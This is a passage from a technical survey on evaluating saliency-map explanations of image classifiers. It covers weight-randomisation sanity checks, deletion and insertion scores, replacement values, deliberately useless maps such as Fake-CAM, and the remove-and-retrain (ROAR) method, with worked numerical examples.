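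They compared each new map with the original using four measures:

- the rank correlation of the scores, with their plus and minus signs
- the rank correlation after dropping the signs
- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two maps
- HOG similarity, which compares the directions of the edges in the two maps

Identical maps score 1 on each measure. To see what unrelated maps score, real maps were compared with random noise for 50 images, and every average score was within 0.005 of zero.

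The method that failed most clearly was guided backpropagation. It computes the gradient backward through the network, but at every ReLU it also sets negative values to zero:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is a unit's activation and $R$ is the signal travelling backward. The resulting maps look cleaner than ordinary gradient maps, which made the method popular. But they hardly changed on any network or dataset, however many layers were random. For a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with entirely random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed this test.

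Gradient maps passed. Grad-CAM passed on some measures, but on SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. The results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient also depended on the measure. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, so the maps still scored as similar to the originals on the three measures that ignore signs or compare visual structure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

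### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. These labels had nothing to do with the pictures, so the networks could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new images. The maps of these networks should differ from those of networks trained on the true labels. For example, if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

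Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many scores in the Integrated Gradients and input times gradient maps changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

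This test is harder to interpret than the weight test. Even a network that memorises has to tell the images apart by their digits, because the rest of each picture is black. A map that highlights the digit could therefore be accurate for both networks.

### Why a map can look like an edge detector

An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Its output can even seem to explain why a classifier labeled an image "dog", because it outlines the dog. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in an image except its edges, guided backpropagation produced much the same map as before.

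They explain the resemblance with a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. For a single row of pixels and a filter with three weights, the output and its gradient are

$$l(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{-1}x_{i-1} + w_0x_i + w_1x_{i+1}), \qquad \frac{\partial l}{\partial x_j} = a_{j-1}w_1 + a_jw_0 + a_{j+1}w_{-1}$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the ReLU at position $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient at a pixel thus depends only on the weights and on which of the three nearest ReLUs are on. Where the brightness is uniform, they are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same score. The pattern can change only at an edge.

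We can apply the arbitrary filter (1, −4, 2), followed by a ReLU, to a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. The filter gives −1 or −5 in the uniform parts, so the ReLUs there are off. Its output is positive only at the last dark pixel, where it is 1 − 4 + 10 = 7. Ignoring the ends of the row, the sizes of the gradient are 0, 0, 1, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0. If we reverse the sign of every weight, they become 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, so the map still peaks at the edge.

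Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. The gradient maps of deep networks did change in their tests, so this example explains why edges appear in maps but not why guided backpropagation keeps them. To explain that, they cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Edges can also appear in the maps of methods that pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad's map after randomisation looks like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

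### Dropped signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods* (2018). They attributed the finding for their method to two choices in the analysis.

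The workshop paper dropped the signs of the scores, and it counted pixels whose score could not have been anything but zero. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to every pixel that matches the replacement image. With a black replacement image, that covers nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST picture, whatever the network's weights. Without signs, these pixels tie for last place in both maps, which inflates the rank correlation. If a share $k$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are random positive numbers, the correlation is about

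$$\rho = \frac{3k}{3k + (1-k)^2}$$

For $k = 0.8$ this is 0.98, though the maps have nothing in common except the black pixels.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. When they dropped the signs and counted only the non-black pixels, it fell sharply at the first step and then levelled off at about 0.4. They attribute the 0.4 to the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the replacement image. In a random network the gradient is effectively noise, but the image still multiplies it. Two maps made from the same image and unrelated noise had an average correlation of 0.424.

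For the function $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(4, 1)$, input times gradient ranks $x_1$ first. If we replace the weights 1 and 3 with two random numbers from the same normal distribution around zero, it still ranks $x_1$ first about 84 per cent of the time, ignoring signs, because 4 is larger than 1. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise conclude that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map, whatever the weights.

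The objection holds for the scores of Integrated Gradients, which do depend on the weights. It is a weaker defence of the heat maps people look at, because these often drop the scores' plus and minus signs. Displays also stretch the scores to fill the colour scale, which hides the fact that a random network's scores add up to almost zero. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. They also say they have not shown that the maps are trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown the opposite. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports rank correlations with and without the signs.

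### When the same map is right for both networks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the images used in the tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. If so, the correct maps for the trained and random networks are much the same, and a method that returns the same map for both is not necessarily flawed. They suspect that ImageNet has a milder form of this problem, because many of its photographs show a single object in the centre.

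They describe this as confounding. The task on which a network trains determines both its weights and the images in the test, so the effect of the weights on the map is mixed up with the effect of the task. Their remedy is to compare the networks over several tasks $t$ that could include the same image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. If the sum includes only the usual task, this is the original test.

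Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than one with random weights. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether an image was complete. In the second, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST images and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape. In the third, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed all three tests. Its map of the espresso and baboon highlighted only the espresso when the network had been trained on the task, and both pictures when the weights were random.

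So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The bone X-ray map may still be misleading, because nobody knows which parts of the X-ray the trained network used, or whether the map should have changed. Yona and Greenfeld rely mainly on example maps and don't report similarity scores. They accept that no one should use a method whose maps are independent of the model, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, since ordinary gradient maps and guided backpropagation both meet it.

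### What the lower layers keep

Starting the randomisation at the top also produces results that conflict with another test. Binder and colleagues (2022) point out that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly under this randomisation, yet clearly beat several gradient methods when researchers cover the highest-scoring regions of an image and track the model's output. Covering parts of an image also has problems, but two tests of the same property should not disagree this much.

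Maps can persist partly because the test randomises the top layers first, while the lower layers still respond to the image as before. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 and another an activation of 1, and the layer above gives each a random weight from the same normal distribution. The stronger feature will still contribute more to the output about 94 per cent of the time. A correct map of the partly random network should therefore resemble the original, but a method that shows this resemblance scores worse on the test. This does not explain why guided backpropagation's maps persisted after every layer had been randomised.

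A noisy map has the opposite advantage, because it resembles no other map and so looks sensitive to the weights. In 2024, Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised versions of the weight test. Their smooth version averages maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise. Their efficient version measures how complex the map is before and after randomising the whole network. The complexity should rise if the map depends on what the network learned. This version does not compare the maps directly, so it needs no similarity measure, but it assumes that a trained network has a simpler map than a random one.

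### How the measure decides the verdict

Recent papers still use the original test, and their results depend heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) presents a small transformer for medical images that produces its own map. The network divides an image into 196 patches, computes evidence for each class in each patch, and averages it to get the logits. Angelakis compared this built-in map and those from several other methods before and after randomising all the weights, using 28 images.

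| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The built-in map hardly changed as measured by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of scores. It changed almost completely by the other two measures, since even unrelated maps would share about 10 per cent of their top patches. Cosine similarity is high whenever all the scores are positive and close together. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, though their rankings are reversed.

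Angelakis warns against relying on the cosine alone, but also calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure. The results for top patches contradict that claim. Integrated Gradients changed most by cosine, but it kept more than twice the share of top patches expected by chance. RISE hardly changed by cosine, yet it kept only the share expected by chance.

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found the reverse pattern, in which rankings stayed almost the same while another similarity measure fell. Their method, SplitLRP, splits a trained network into two streams whose weights are never negative and runs relevance propagation through them. They randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, which turn its visual features into class scores. SplitLRP's maps from before and after had a rank correlation of at least 0.999 and a HOG similarity of at least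 0.994, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. On SSIM alone, SplitLRP would look more sensitive to the weights than Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.58. But Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.10, so its ranking had almost completely changed.

Zimmermann and Loho accept that SplitLRP is insensitive here. They blame the non-negative weights, which make the backward signals so large that changes in the last layers have little effect. Some similarity was expected because only the top layers were random, but other methods changed far more in the same experiment. One version of SplitLRP placed its highest score on the labelled object in 87 per cent of images, compared with 80 per cent for Integrated Gradients. So a map can locate the object well even if its ranking barely changes when the layers that choose the class are random.

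Another option is to compare the calculations behind the maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats a method's backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels. It measures the distance between two such sets on a scale from 0 (identical paths) to 1 (no paths in common). For a form of relevance propagation on the ViT-B/16 transformer, the distance after full randomisation was as large as between two unrelated random networks. Yet the maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value, the highest of all the methods compared. Much of the change in the calculation was lost when the method reduced it to one score per pixel. Knowing this helps researchers who want to repair the method, but a user who sees only the map still cannot tell the trained network from the random one.

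### What a pass proves

Two networks with the same architecture can rely on different pixels, so a method whose maps never depend on the weights cannot be faithful to both. A method must pass the test to be faithful in this sense. But a failure on one network and one set of images is conclusive only if the trained and random networks rely on different pixels.

Passing the test is not sufficient to show that a method's maps are accurate. A program that draws new random scores every time would pass, since its maps never resemble each other. So would a method that explained the answer "dog" with the gradient of the logit for "cat", because that gradient also depends on the weights. Attention rollout's ranking changed a good deal in Angelakis's test, yet the method gives the same map for every class.

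Developers can also change a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies input times gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation so that the classes compete for pixels, which sets some scores to zero. Both methods then pass. The paper suggests that the change may also improve the maps, but passing does not establish that. It calls for subtler tests, because randomising a whole layer or training on corrupted data changes a network drastically. A user usually needs a map to distinguish between two trained networks, such as one that recognises dogs by their heads and one that recognises them by the lawn around them. To test that, experimenters have to know which feature a network uses, for instance because they planted a watermark in its training images.

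## What do deletion and insertion scores measure?

If a saliency map ranks pixels correctly, removing them in that order, highest first, should lower the classifier's score faster than removing them in another order. Experimenters can test this on the trained network itself, without randomising any weights or knowing beforehand which feature the network uses. They do have to choose what replaces the removed pixels, and that choice can change which map scores best.

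### How the tests work

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, described the procedure that later papers call pixel flipping. They divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and sort the squares by their scores in the map. Then they fill the squares with random colours one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the network's output $f$ after each step. The map's score is the average fall in output:

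$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares are removed, $L$ is the total number of squares removed, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. The name is short for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger area is better.

Samek and colleagues removed 100 squares, about 16 per cent of the picture, from each of 5,040 images in each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area on all three, ahead of deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. Gradient maps did worst, and on one collection, SUN397, they did worse than a random order. The network had trained on a different collection of scenes, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are less informative for images unlike its training images.

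*RISE* introduced the two versions in widest use. Deletion has four steps:

1. Record the network's probability for the class on the intact image.
2. Set the next $N$ highest-ranked pixels to zero and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

For recorded values $h_0, \dots, h_n$ at equal steps, the area is

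$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2}$$

With a good map, the probability drops sharply early on, so a lower deletion area is better. Insertion instead starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the real pixels, highest-ranked first, and a higher insertion area is better.

The two tests use different replacement values for practical reasons. A classifier may label an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon, so the insertion test uses a blurred canvas to make such errors less likely. Blur doesn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Samek and colleagues had compared four replacements and also found that blurring removed too little information. But *RISE* gives another reason for using blur in the insertion test: it raised every method's scores.

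On ImageNet pictures and a network called ResNet-50, the scores were as follows.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE came first in both the deletion and insertion tests. It probably had an advantage in the deletion test because it builds its maps from the network's scores on images with many pixels set to zero, and deletion also sets pixels to zero.

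A single area can hide the shape of the curve. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports pixel flipping on two networks, with the removed pixels replaced by a simple infill. The output fell fastest at first with Integrated Gradients, but then the decline stalled. A test that stops early, as Samek and colleagues' does, would therefore favour Integrated Gradients more than one that continues to the last pixel. Testers also choose whether to track a class's logit or its probability, which depends on the other classes' logits too.

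### An example in which the winner changes

The function $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ has two inputs, which can be removed in only two orders. At $(4, 1)$, input times gradient ranks $x_1$ first, and the gradient ranks $x_2$ first. The table shows the output at this point before removal, after the first removal and after the second.

| Replacement value | Removed first | Output | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
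| (0, 0) | $x_1$ | 7, 3, 0 | 3.25 |
| (0, 0) | $x_2$ | 7, 4, 0 | 3.75 |
| (3, 0) | $x_1$ | 7, 6, 3 | 5.5 |
| (3, 0) | $x_2$ | 7, 4, 3 | 4.5 |

With zeros as the replacement, removing $x_1$ first gives the lower area, so input times gradient scores better. With (3, 0), removing $x_2$ first gives the lower area, so the gradient scores better, even though the function, the input and both maps are unchanged. Insertion ranks the maps the same way as deletion in both tests. Starting from (0, 0), restoring $x_1$ first gives 0, 4, 7 and restoring $x_2$ first gives 0, 3, 7. Starting from (3, 0), the same orders give 3, 4, 7 and 3, 6, 7.

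The same thing happens in any linear model. Replacing input $i$ with $x'_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $w_i$ is the input's weight, and removing the inputs with the largest drops first gives the lowest deletion area. Integrated Gradients gives each input this same score when it starts from $x'$, and so does occlusion when it fills with $x'$. So the best map in the test is one made with the test's own replacement value. A deletion score measures how well a map's ranking predicts the effect of one kind of removal, so a user interested in another kind may need a different map.

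### Scores that use the size of the attributions

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. A map with scores of 10, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one with 3, 2 and 1. Faithfulness correlation also takes the sizes into account. The earlier example replaced one input at a time, but the metric can also replace groups of pixels $G$ and correlate each group's total score with the resulting drop in output:

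$$\mathrm{corr}_G\Big(\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus G})\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the map's score for pixel $i$, and $x_{\setminus G}$ is the image with the group replaced. This metric also depends on the replacement value. When the pixels were replaced with zeros, input times gradient had a correlation of 1 and the gradient had a correlation of −1. When they are replaced with (3, 0), the drops are 1 and 3, and the two correlations swap.

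Infidelity is the average squared error of the output changes that the scores predict. It is stricter because the predictions must match the size of each change, not just rise and fall with it. For a linear function, the gradient predicts every change exactly, whatever the perturbations. For other functions, which explanation has the lower infidelity can depend on how large the tester chooses to make the perturbations. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ is 0. If we lower $x$ by 0.5, the output stays at 1 and the gradient's prediction is exact. If we lower $x$ by 2, the output falls by 1 and the gradient's squared error is 1. A score of 0.5, the average slope between 0 and 2, predicts the large change exactly but has a squared error of 0.0625 on the small one.

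Symmetric relevance gain is an attempt to reduce the dependence on the replacement value. The experimenter removes the pixels twice, once with the least important first (LIF) and once with the most important first (MIF), and subtracts the areas:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = A_{\mathrm{LIF}} - A_{\mathrm{MIF}}$$

A replacement that quickly ruins any image lowers both curves, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of this effect. Samek and colleagues had already used this difference in 2015 to compare ways of replacing pixels. If both tests use the same replacement value, the least-important-first curve is the insertion curve read backwards, so the gain equals insertion minus deletion. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024), which compares many variants of methods that hide parts of the image, adopted the gain because neither curve alone ranks explanations consistently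 when the replacement changes.

Even after the subtraction, the winner in the example above depends on the replacement values. Ranking $x_1$ first gives a gain of $3.75 - 3.25 = 0.5$ with zeros, but $4.5 - 5.5 = -1$ with (3, 0). Ranking $x_2$ first gives the same gains with opposite signs.

### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the replacement value matters for real networks. It computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The experiments covered 11 replacements, including zero, a random colour, the average colour of the image or of the whole dataset, two kinds of noise, and pixels shuffled from the same picture. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so an author could favour a particular method by choosing a replacement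 that suits it. Deletion rankings were equally unstable on a vision transformer. Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet-50 and somewhat less steady on the transformer.

Symmetric relevance gain did not solve the problem either, since its rankings of 12 methods also varied across 10 replacements. Picard and colleagues say its inventors reported more consistent results because they tested only replacements that remove little information.

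Picard and colleagues state two propositions about linear models to show that the instability isn't limited to deep networks. The first is that input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the lowest possible deletion score when the replacement value is zero. This is correct and follows from the argument above, since all four rank the pixels of a linear model's input by $w_i x_i$.

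In the second proposition, "removing" a pixel means adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it. Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad now achieve the lowest deletion score, but their proof has the order backwards. The noise averages +0.5, so it raises the average output by half the pixel's weight. The score is lowest when the pixels with the smallest weights are removed first, and the gradient puts them last. For $x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(4, 1)$, the gradient's order gives average outputs of 7, 8.5 and 9, while the reverse order gives 7, 7.5 and 9. The gradient's order would be best if removal lowered every pixel by the same amount.

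This mistake does not undermine the wider claim that the replacement value can decide which method wins, because the switch from (0, 0) to (3, 0) shows this without any noise. It also does not affect the experiments, because they replaced pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them.

The steadiness of insertion is a doubtful advantage. At each step of both tests, Picard and colleagues used the network's internal features to measure how far the altered image was from the nearest training image. They report that 80 per cent of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while 80 per cent of the deletion score comes from images that are fairly normal by this measure. The 80 per cent looks more like a cut-off they chose than a share they measured, because their plot marks the steps in which 80 per cent of the area under the curve accumulates. The tests still clearly differ,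 because deletion starts with a natural photograph and gains most of its area before the picture is badly damaged, whereas insertion starts with an image that contains only the replacement.

In their view, insertion mainly measures how quickly restoring a map's top pixels produces an image the network can handle. Some methods may do this well with almost any replacement for the missing pixels. That would explain the stable ranking, but the reason would have little to do with how the network classified the original photograph.

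### A replacement made for each network

Picard and colleagues want a replacement value that removes information without making the image unlike the network's training data. They measured removal by how far the logits shrank, and found that the existing replacements that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. The replacements also weren't neutral, since ResNet-50 often assigned a class with high confidence to an image made up entirely of one of them.

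Their alternative is a picture calculated for each network. They search for an image that brings the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible, so that only the final layer's constants determine the logits. The search keeps the strength $r$ of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and varies only the phases $\theta$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\theta})\big) \big\|^2$$

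Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into pixels. Using the resulting picture as the replacement removed information more efficiently than the fixed replacements did and kept the image closer to the training data.

The picture differs greatly between networks, so a comparison of two networks would use two different replacements. The search may also miss the best picture, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Even if a picture removes evidence while making the image look less strange to the network, that doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct. Other researchers have tried retraining the network on images with missing pixels, or filling the gaps with realistic content, but that content can restore the evidence that the deletion removed.

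### Can the scores rank the maps of a single image?

Published comparisons usually report an average over thousands of images. A user often wants to know which map to trust for one image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a measure from psychological testing to find out whether the average helps. They treated each image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods, and computed how well the judges agree:

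$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. This quantity, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images. They compared gradient maps, input times gradient, SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a form of relevance propagation) and an edge detector that ignores the network. They replaced individual pixels with either the dataset's average or random colours. The highest alpha in any version of the test was 0.48. Leaving out the edge detector, which ranked near the bottom for most images in that version, reduced it to 0.37. With random colours and no edge detector, alpha was 0.13.

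Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the methods, since one could explain frogs better and another lorries. Even so, a method that scores better on average may well score worse on the user's next image.

Much of the ranking of saliency methods reversed when the order of removal changed. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, input times gradient did best if the average colour replaced them, and SHAP did best if random colours did. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and input times gradient came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting those areas with an average colour removes little that the network uses. The edge detector does badly when the most relevant pixels are removed first,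 partly because replacing the pixels along an edge with one colour leaves the edge visible.

The score also depends on the image. For SHAP, the output drops from removing the most relevant and the least relevant pixels had a rank correlation of 0.77 across images. So images with larger drops after losing their supposedly important pixels also tended to have larger drops after losing the unimportant ones. A deletion score therefore seems to partly reflect how easily any damage to that image changes the network's output.

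Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network, so they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong rather than a general law. But metrics disagree on other networks too. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks attribution methods by eleven faithfulness metrics, including deletion, insertion, faithfulness correlation and infidelity, and a method's rank can differ widely from one metric to another.

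### Maps that are wrong on purpose

A deliberately useless map offers a simple check on any metric, since it ought to get a bad score. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built one called Fake-CAM. It gives every pixel a score of 1 except the one in the top left corner, which gets 0. They used it to test average drop, a popular metric for Grad-CAM and its relatives. Average drop multiplies the image by the map and measures the percentage of confidence lost:

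$$100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; y - o)}{y}$$

where $y$ is the network's score for the full image and $o$ is its score for the multiplied image. A low value is supposed to mean that the map kept everything the network needed.

Fake-CAM preserves the network's confidence because its map keeps almost the whole image. On VGG-16, over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, its average drop was 0.15 per cent, compared with 66.42 for Grad-CAM and 26.13 for the best real method. It also had the highest average increase, the share of images for which multiplying by the map raises the network's confidence.

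Fake-CAM had a much worse deletion score than any real method on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested. On VGG-16 it scored 32.87, while the real methods scored between 8.82 and 11.59. It also had the worst insertion score on five of the networks, but on VGG-16 it scored 35.70, better than Grad-CAM (19.56) and two other published methods. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied, so their order in these tests depends on how the software breaks ties, not on the network.

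Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, which also penalises maps that highlight too much, and Fake-CAM's ADCC was close to zero. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) presents another useless map, whose ADCC was comparable to those of real methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks. This map gives nearly every pixel a score of 0.5. Multiplying the photograph by it only dims the photograph, so the network still recognises the object, and the penalty for highlighting too much is only moderate. A removal test called ROAD, which blends the removed pixels into their surroundings and compares the two orders of removal, gave low scores to this map and to two other useless ones, including a random one.

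### The case for comparing with a random order

Removal tests still have a limited use despite these results. Suppose an experimenter fixes the network, the images, the replacement value and the number of pixels removed at each step, then compares a map's order with many random orders. Only the order of removal differs between runs. If the output falls faster with the map's order than with the random orders, the map must contain some information about how the network responds to that kind of removal. The replacement value doesn't have to be ideal, because the random orders use the same one.

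The evidence mostly supports using these scores to separate informative maps from uninformative ones. Relevance propagation and deconvolution scored better than random pixel orders on all three of Samek and colleagues' image collections. Fake-CAM had poor deletion scores on every network, and the edge detector usually ranked low when Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first. Ranking two informative maps is much harder, and changing the replacement value can reverse the result.

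But the random order has to damage the image in a way comparable to the map being tested. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran pixel flipping on VGG-16 and found that the output fell faster with a random map than with Grad-CAM. They reject the conclusion that the random map is the better explanation. The output probably fell faster with the random map because scattered small holes disrupt textures across the whole picture, while following Grad-CAM's smooth map removes one connected region and leaves the rest intact. A fairer control for Grad-CAM would be an equally smooth map in the wrong place, such as Grad-CAM's own map shifted to a random position.

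## Can pixels be removed without making the image strange to the model?

A classifier's score can fall after pixels are removed for two reasons. The pixels may have held information that the network used, or the altered picture may be so unlike the training images that the network reacts to it erratically. A deletion score cannot separate the two. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. So the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information a network needs, but the original network couldn't use it.

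In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares in a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 classified the result as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Over many images, its predictions shifted towards a few such classes. The network seems to have treated the black squares as part of the picture. This also made a removal test of LIME uninformative, because blacking out the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the network's predictions no faster than blacking out random ones.

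Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to the usual way of stating the problem. They argue that, for a given network, the changed input must have caused the fall, because nothing else changed. They worry instead that the network never learned how to respond to such inputs, so its response depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

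Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training image. The functions $x_1 + 3x_2$, $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and $3x_1 + x_2$ give the same output on all of these images, so the training data give no basis for choosing among them. Each function gives 16 at $(4, 4)$. If we replace $x_1$ with 0, the output falls by 4, 8 or 12, depending on the function. Each figure is correct for its own function, but the data don't determine its size.

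### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, from 10 to 90 per cent of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

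They repeated the training five times for each of 18 methods, on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. The table shows some of the ImageNet results with 90 per cent of the pixels removed.

| Order of removal | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
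| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 |

Three popular methods did worse than removing pixels in a random order, although they had all seemed to work without retraining. Guided backpropagation did slightly beat the random order on all three datasets when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed, so the results were less uniform than Hooker and colleagues say. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did not help. Two methods that also use noisy copies did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels.

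ROAR's drawback is that it tests a different network from the one the maps explain. In the example with two equal inputs, a network retrained without $x_1$ could learn $4x_2$ and perform just as well. ROAR would then show no effect from removing $x_1$, even though all three original functions use it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant inputs.

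Their own demonstration of ROAR shows how far the two networks can differ. They generated points with 16 inputs,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

where the class depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. Only four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four inputs carry information about the class. A ranking that put the other 12 first was meant to be the worst possible. Without retraining, removing those 12 quickly reduced the accuracy of a linear model. With retraining, accuracy held until the four informative inputs began to go.

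Hooker and colleagues take this as a success for ROAR. But the best linear weights for these data are proportional to

$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2 + 0.01}\, d$$

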